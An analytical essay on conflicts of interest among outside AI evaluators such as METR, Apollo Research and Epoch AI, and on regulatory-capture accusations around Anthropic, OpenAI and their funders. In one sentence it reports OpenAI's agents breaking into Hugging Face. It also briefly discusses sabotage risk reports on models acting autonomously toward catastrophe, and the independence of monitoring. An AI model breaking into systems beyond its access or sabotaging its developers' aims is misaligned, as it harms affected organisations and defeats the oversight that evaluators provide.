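Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR probably had no good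 alternative to these tokens, since Anthropic was unlikely to let it put confidential data into a rival's model.

There is little sign that this help softened METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same visit, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which an evaluator worried about losing its free tokens could easily have left out.

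### How METR handles conflicts among its staff

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR records in full the potential conflicts of staff who work on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust" in the assessment (quoted in Bak-Coleman). METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

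This test can cover much more than shares and salaries, because a friendship or an old job counts if it would worry an outsider. But METR has to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who like and trust a colleague are poor judges of how her connections look to strangers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would cost little compared with METR's budget, and people outside the AI safety community would be making the judgement.

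One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which cites METR's own disclosures. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but the American accounting profession's code of conduct requires auditors to be taken off an audit while they are seeking work with the client. Unless METR also sharply limited this person's role, disclosing the talks would not meet that standard.

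The other case concerns the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer if OpenAI first approached him then, but if he was discussing the seat during the investigation, the conflict began before he joined.

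Such ties hurt evaluators politically even when they do not harm their work. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to testing models.

Readers often can't check METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not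 discuss. This is far better than silent editing, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of what the hidden evidence showed, which makes a possible job offer to one of the assessors more worrying.

METR also keeps some information about itself private. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of secrecy, which range from public to known only to a small internal group. They apply to METR's funding and relationships with developers as well as to unreleased models. METR's list of supporters ends with "many others", so the list is incomplete.

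### Apollo Research's case for fees

Apollo Research asks developers to pay the market price for its evaluations. It wants evaluation to become an industry like other established ones, in which evaluators earn a fair living. It accepts that other arrangements may prove better later.

Apollo has four rules to limit the conflict of interest that fees create. It refuses work if the fee depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. It does not accept separate grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in that developer's evaluation.

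The last rule is firmer than METR's test because it does not require anyone to guess how an interest would look to outsiders. It is also narrower. As published, it would exclude an employee who owned Anthropic shares but not one whose best friend ran the team under review. Apollo describes these rules as only part of its policy, so the rest may cover friends and relatives.

A fixed fee still leaves Apollo with an incentive to be hired again, but its approach has one advantage over METR's. Apollo owes only competent work to a developer that pays the going rate, while METR receives something valuable for free and could lose it at any time. Apollo's ban on separate grants might even rule out free tokens for unrelated research, depending on whether Apollo counts tokens as a grant.

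### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI learned about the risks of taking developers' money from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the questions and the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch would hold back.

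Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. OpenAI was therefore advertising a record score on a test that it had paid for and had most of the answers to. Epoch thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper that day but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them.

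The rest came out the following month, when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described how the mathematicians who wrote the problems had kept them secret by signing confidentiality agreements and not discussing them by email. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would get the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the benchmark, without naming the company. The contract would have let Epoch tell all of them that an AI company was the funder, so Epoch was partly responsible for the failure.

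Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. A mathematician who had contributed to the benchmark doubted that even a written promise would be reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether the company had kept it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without breaking the promise. A developer that has a hard test in-house can run it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise their scores. Developers without the answers would have to ask Epoch to score each attempt.

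No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Those problems were not ready. Even a finished set of 50 gives only a rough check, because the margin of error at a score of around 25% is about 12 percentage points in either direction. Such a test could reveal wholesale cheating but might miss a modest boost to the score.

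Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to publish the same information about its benchmarks. It now attaches a notice to its FrontierMath results. The version archived by Our World in Data states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI. Its website lists two more FrontierMath projects for the company in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data, as well as contracts with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profits mainly on its public research, so developers also help pay for its independent work.

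Epoch discloses who its clients are but not how much they pay. A reader of the LessWrong post guessed that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. If the higher figure is right and OpenAI covered it, the contract was about half the size of the $4.13 million grant that Epoch received from Open Philanthropy in 2024. Outsiders need the amounts as well as the names because losing a client that large would hurt Epoch.

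### A shared standard and its gaps

Evaluators have also begun to write rules together. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist helps evaluators apply these rules to each report.

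Bak-Coleman thinks the checklist misses obvious conflicts. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, not those who have just left or hope to join. METR could therefore truthfully answer "no" even if one of its assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

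He gives two examples of past work that the checklist did not catch. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

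His criticism of the checklist is fair, though he gives too little weight to the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts. METR revealed the job talks even though no question on the form covered them. Specific questions are still worth adding, because a general duty depends on people recognising their own conflicts.

AEF-1 also allows a developer to own part of a company that evaluates its rival. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but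 not vote on the affected recommendations.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter terms for embedded evaluators in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on developers to use evaluators that they do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and not to make any payment depend on the findings. Epoch would struggle to meet these terms at OpenAI because it has other contracts there. Goodfire's position is less clear, because a company with a small stake in an evaluator does not own it in the usual sense.

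### Who could review Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer named METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as examples of nonprofits that might do this work. METR already does some of it, and lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

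METR should meet the condition as an organisation, since it takes no money from Anthropic or Anthropic's staff. Free tokens benefit METR, but they do not become more valuable to it when Anthropic's share price rises. An assessor negotiating for a job at Anthropic is a harder case, because the offer may well include shares.

Epoch could fail the condition through its own investments, because it keeps part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks and Anthropic is now a listed company. If Epoch or a fund it invests in has bought Anthropic shares, Epoch has a financial interest in the company, however small. Any fees Apollo receives from Anthropic would also give it a financial relationship with the company, but one that depends more on future contracts than on how well Anthropic does.

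### Money from shareholders and intermediaries

None of METR's, Apollo's or Epoch's published funding rules limits donations from a developer's outside investors. METR has to refuse $100 from a junior Anthropic engineer, but it can accept much larger sums from Jaan Tallinn, who probably owns about 1% of the company. There is some reason to be stricter with employees, who have a manager to please and a career to protect, but a rule meant to preserve METR's "perceived impartiality" should also account for a stake worth billions. Bak-Coleman makes the same complaint about AEF-1, which lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

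Intermediaries make these interests harder to see. METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and METR does not name the people who paid into them. Some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money may have reached METR through RAND. METR's ban would apply to an Anthropic employee who told a fund to support METR. It would probably not apply if she gave to a pooled fund whose managers then chose METR themselves, even if she had guessed that they would.

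Epoch's donor list is a better model. It names Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Carl Shulman as the donors behind three gifts from donor-advised funds, where other charities might have listed only the fund. It also records that $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner came through Manifund.

The list does not mention that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Evaluators could ask every large donor about major holdings in AI developers, excluding ordinary index funds, and publish the answers next to the donors' names. They would not have to refuse any donations, and Tallinn would have little reason to object, since he already discusses his investment in public.

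## Accusations of regulatory capture against Anthropic and the groups its backers fund

Donors' stakes in AI developers have also led critics to accuse Anthropic and its backers of regulatory capture, that is, of shaping the law to suit themselves.

Most versions of the charge hold that strict rules help big companies. Suppose a licence to build advanced AI cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close. The licence would have this effect even if its supporters sincerely wanted to make AI safer. To prove capture, a critic therefore has to show both that Anthropic's backers influenced policy and that the resulting rules favour Anthropic.

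Critics disagree about who is capturing whom. Politico's reporting in 2023 started the argument. Since then David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, has directly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. OpenAI, the writer Kevin Bass and the campaigner Holly Elmore have also made accusations.

| Accuser | Alleged target | Alleged method | Alleged winner |
|---|---|---|---|
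| Critics in Politico, 2023 | Congress and the White House | Donors pay for staff and research that favour licensing | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sacks, 2025 | State and federal lawmakers | Anthropic frightens them into passing strict rules | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Nonprofits that criticise OpenAI | Investors in its competitors fund them | Those competitors |
| Bass, 2026 | METR, journalists and policy groups | They depend on donors' Anthropic shares | Anthropic and the groups themselves |
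| Elmore | The AI safety movement | Funders turn away groups that want to halt AI development | Anthropic |

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped start. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

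Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that few companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, disagreed, saying that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and help smaller ones that were exempt. Both could be right, but about different laws. Requiring every developer to have a licence would hurt start-ups, while requiring one only for the most powerful models would spare them until they grew large enough to need it.

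The funding is well documented, but the fellows' influence on licensing is mostly inferred. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the proposal. Another senator's fellow had little to do with AI policy. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk, although Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also wrote in that document that it valued ideological diversity.

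Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. By that standard, the arrangement was a poor one even if the fellows' advice was unbiased.

The record on licensing does not fit a plan to enrich Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it, but Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant and owned no shares in it. Karnofsky's household had a clearer financial interest, since his wife owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

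Some of the critics Politico quoted also thought that talk of future catastrophes distracted lawmakers from bias, privacy and copyright, where new rules might cost AI companies more in the short term. State lawmakers still seem to have paid attention to present-day issues. By December 2025 the states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of which dealt with deepfakes or transparency, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*.

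### RAND and the executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of very powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Politico reported that December that RAND researchers had been a driving force behind these reporting requirements. RAND had taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, according to the article's summary, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023).

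Senator Ted Cruz later gave more detail in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress a month earlier. RAND had described its role as giving initial recommendations for some provisions.

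RAND's influence on the order is the best-supported part of the case for regulatory capture. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was an Anthropic trustee when Biden signed it, though trustees have no financial stake in the company. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* shows that Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, recommended a $2.5 million gift to RAND that year. Levine had told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic either.

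It is less clear whether the money changed RAND's advice. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who testified to Congress, had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining RAND, so they already had contacts and expertise there. RAND said it had strict rules against influence by funders. But some of its staff worried that it had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Brendan Bordelon, who wrote the Politico story.

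Bordelon said even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely feared AI. He was more worried that experts who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's priorities were reluctant to say so publicly because it funded so many groups in Washington. That reluctance could skew advice even if no funder asked for a particular conclusion, much as grants from like-minded donors could skew the evidence on Anthropic.

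The order did little to protect Anthropic from competition. Its reporting rules mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. They required companies to file reports but not to get a licence, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2023, Alstott had emailed contacts a stronger proposal, a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the contacts to keep it off the public internet because, RAND said, it was unfinished.

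Cruz's letter also overstated some of the ties. It described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after he had left. It called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although Moskovitz and Tuna, not Anthropic or OpenAI, supplied most of its money.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later raised similar questions about limits on chip exports to China. It reported that Matheny, while in the White House, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Buchanan helped design the limits, and in 2025 Anthropic urged Trump to keep them.

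The limits could help Anthropic compete with Chinese developers. But the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so CSET's donor was not paying for his White House work. Buchanan said he followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter is evidence that the company liked the policy, but not that the company or its investors caused it.

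### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He mainly blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he thought was harming start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

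Anthropic answered more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Amodei, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

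Sacks was right that Anthropic had promoted state regulation. It publicly endorsed SB 53 and had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But the exemption contradicts his claim about start-ups, at least for this law. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would spend a larger share of it on compliance than Anthropic would, so Anthropic might gain a small advantage over medium-sized rivals, but it would gain almost none over OpenAI or Google, which can easily afford to write safety plans.

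Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks's theory that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks warned that models would wait in long queues for approval, as at the DMV, the office where Americans get their driving licences. A delay that a large company could survive might ruin a small one, but this is a better argument against mandatory approval than against SB 53.

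Amodei replied that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that would slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running models takes so much computing. That concentration would help Anthropic with or without regulation.

Another investor, Gavin Baker, had said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might become the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". A second-hand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence of a plan, and there was no sign in federal rules that any such plan was succeeding. Almost three years after Biden's order, Kahn wrote that a San Francisco sandwich shop still faced more federal regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic.

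Sacks had his own financial interests in AI while he was at the White House. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, under waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in the rest. He helped write an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order could benefit many companies in his portfolio. By May 2026 he was co-chairing the president's science council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

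### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had already begun asking who funded its own critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit that then had three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, 2025). It had also worked on SB 53, and the subpoena asked for Calvin's private communications about the bill. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

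Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' funders owned shares in its competitors. According to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, the possible funders included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the Anthropic investors Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

It is reasonable to ask any group that lobbies for new laws about its donors' investments, and a list of donors would have answered O'Leary's question. But OpenAI asked for much more. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

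Some of the suspicions were far-fetched. OpenAI suspected that a group called CANI had ties to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The company's owners were an elderly couple who had named it after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, on the grounds that Musk did not fund it. That answered only part of OpenAI's inquiry, which also covered other competitors. Neither Goldman nor Al-Sibai establishes whether any of Anthropic's investors had given Encode money.

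The Midas Project had a small link to Anthropic through its 2024 grant, which was funded by Tallinn, a part-owner of the company. But that grant helped pay for criticism that could also be directed at Anthropic.

While legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation, but Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

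### Bass's argument about METR

Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass, made the broadest accusation in September 2026. He argued that METR, safety journalists and policy groups all depended on the Anthropic shares he believed Good Ventures owned.

Bass argued that the funding forms a loop. When Anthropic's shares rise, he said, Good Ventures has more to give, and it pays for louder warnings about AI, including through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting in outlets such as *TIME* and *Science*. The warnings increase demand for regulation, and METR grows to meet that demand. Because the money would run out if Anthropic failed, he argued, none of the groups could risk hurting the company. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

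Parts of the accusation are true. Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, and Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic. Tarbell's link to the same donors is also well documented. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder, and Longview Philanthropy has donated to Tarbell and supports METR through its funds.

Bass's central claim about METR is much weaker. METR bans money from developers and their staff, which contradicts the claim that Anthropic pays it, although METR does use free tokens from Anthropic. Any money METR has received from Moskovitz and Tuna probably came through intermediaries and was small compared with its other funding. Good Ventures' ownership of the shares is also unconfirmed. The Washington Examiner wrote that Moskovitz had transferred his stake to "his charity" but did not name the charity.

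The couple were funding AI safety work about six years before Anthropic existed, so their Anthropic shares cannot explain why they started. The shares could still influence what their advisers fund now, but most of the couple's money came from Facebook, so they would not lose all of it if Anthropic failed.

Bass has a stronger argument when he complains that everyone involved belongs to the same community. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Amodei's involvement with effective altruism dates to 2008. He was an early supporter of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. People who have shared friends and beliefs for that long may make the same mistakes without any financial reason to. If so, the donors' Anthropic shares matter less than Bass thinks, and selling them would not solve the problem.

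METR's findings could hardly disprove Bass's theory, because he could say that a warning about Anthropic's models feeds the fear that leads to regulation, and that a finding that they are safe protects the share price. METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk while criticising the company's evidence, and Bass could fit that into his theory as well. Records of who paid METR would be a better test, and so far they mostly count against him.

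### The opposite charge

Elmore's complaint that Coefficient Giving turned down PauseAI US to serve Anthropic amounts to a wider charge that the shared funders make things too easy for the company. She had made a related argument by 2023. A comment on the EA Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* reports her view that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence.

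This older argument is more plausible than the newer one. Open Philanthropy had made its OpenAI grant mainly for influence, and a funder that wants developers to listen may well avoid groups that protest outside their offices, even if it owns no shares. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's share price affected the decision about PauseAI. Elmore also has an interest in the dispute, since her group would have received the money.

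Her charge and Sacks's are less contradictory than they look. An investor who cared only about profit would want rules strict enough to burden Anthropic's rivals but not to stop Anthropic. Many people with moderate views about AI risk would support the same rules. Support for a law like SB 53 is therefore poor evidence of anyone's motives. A donor or grantee reveals more by doing something that could cost Anthropic money.

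Tallinn's grants to MIRI and Moskovitz's call for a slowdown both meet that test. Coefficient Giving could help settle the question by publishing, with the applicants' permission, the main reasons it turns down groups that campaign for a pause.

### Critics with money from Anthropic's backers

Politico published a draft bill, leaked in October 2026, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its rules were weaker than many safety advocates wanted. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than a rival federal bill in some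 ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

The draft would have cut back state powers, so it fits badly with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was promoting state regulation. It fits much better with an older idea of regulatory capture, in which a company helps write lenient rules for itself. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

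Calvin, by then a critic of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, included the bill in a list of nine complaints. He also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop development unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. He pointed out that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on its internal use of models.

Amodei answered him at length, conceding that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. If he is right about SB 53, Anthropic wanted a tougher law in California in 2025 and a fairly permissive one in Washington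 a year later, a record that both Sacks and Elmore could quote selectively.

The Center for AI Safety's opposition to Anthropic is better evidence about the company's backers, because they have certainly funded the center. It received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and more than $1 million of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warned about. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

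A group mainly concerned with the value of its donors' shares would not have made the statement that day. The statement contradicts Bass's claim that nobody in this network can risk damaging Anthropic, and it makes Elmore's claim harder to apply to every group these donors support. But the grants came before the statement, and the center may have been prepared to lose future ones. If its funding from Coefficient Giving or Tallinn falls sharply over the next few years, Elmore will have a stronger case.

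## Whether donors with shares in a developer weaken or strengthen evaluators

Bass accused a network of evaluators, journalists and policy groups. The same month, Gyges made the narrower charge that METR cannot act as a meaningful check on Anthropic. This charge is easier to test because METR has published a lot about Anthropic and some comparable work on its rivals.

### The case that they weaken evaluators

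Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison was absurd because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff would be checking on their friends, or their boss's friends, for a nonprofit salary.

Gyges had four complaints about METR's independence. First, investors in Anthropic were the main funders of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supported METR's parent organisation and used to employ several prominent METR staff. Second, METR itself has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. He added that an evaluator's managers control her career and may also have friends at the company. Third, he objected to METR's free tokens. Fourth, he pointed out that Anthropic could remove METR at any time if it did not "play nice".

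Only the complaint about shared money concerns the donors' shares. If Jaan Tallinn sold all his Anthropic stock, METR's staff would have the same friends and free tokens, and they would still need Anthropic's permission to enter its building. Gyges makes a good case that METR is less independent than an auditor, but a much weaker one that its donors are the reason.

He also complained that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. He is right that a group that size cannot follow everything Anthropic does. But the obvious remedy is a bigger budget, which mostly means more donations for an evaluator that refuses developers' money.

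Anthropic changed its terms a month after the essay. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR would publish its own results, and Anthropic would have no veto over its risk analysis. The new terms partly answer the complaint about access, though Anthropic can still end the arrangement. They do not address shared money, because the rule on shares covers evaluators but not their donors.

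### The case that they strengthen them

METR says independent funding is "crucial" to its choice of research and helps it keep that research accurate. In 2022, when the team that became METR started, no law required outside evaluation and few developers were paying for it. Open Philanthropy and FTX gave money to the team's parent organisation. Without donors like these, the team might have had to charge developers, or might never have existed.

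The donors' defenders also argue that the donors care more about AI risk than about their returns. The donors' behaviour supports this to some extent, since Tallinn funds groups that want to stop Anthropic's work, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares away. An investor can also have a selfish reason to want a tough evaluator. A hidden flaw in Claude could later cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money, so someone who plans to hold the shares for ten years would rather hear about it now. This reason is weaker for a shareholder who is about to sell. Many of Anthropic's early shareholders will first be able to sell in 2027, when bad news would cost them most.

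These are good reasons to prefer donations to developers' fees, but they do not show that it helps for donors to own shares. The Audacious Project's grant let METR refuse fees just as well as an Anthropic investor's money would have. In 2022, though, evaluators had few other donors, so the defence is more convincing for the early grants than for those made now, when more donors are available.

### How bias could enter

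A donor's shares could bias an evaluator's work through the choice of questions, the wording of findings or the decision not to publish something.

Donors influence which questions get studied by choosing whom to fund. As with gifts from Anthropic's staff, an investor's grants could favour work on monitoring Claude over work on whether to train it, even if every report were honest. Outsiders could detect this bias only by looking at many grants together, ideally alongside the applications the donor rejected.

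Biased wording would make a conclusion milder than the evidence warrants. Suppose an evaluator tests a monitoring system for a week and cannot tell whether it is reliable. She could write "we found no serious failures" or "we could not establish that the system works". Both statements would be true, but only the first would reassure a reader. If donors' shares caused this bias, Anthropic should get the reassuring version more often than its rivals.

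Unpublished findings would be the hardest for outsiders to detect. An evaluator might drop an awkward result, agree to a redaction without much argument, or let a company withdraw from a study. To notice a pattern, outsiders would need to know which projects the evaluator had started as well as which it had published.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Holden Karnofsky, a former adviser to METR, was one of the Anthropic report's four main authors. METR may well have been right, but its agreement is weak evidence of independence because it was reviewing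 the work of someone it knew well.

METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, was also fairly gentle. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

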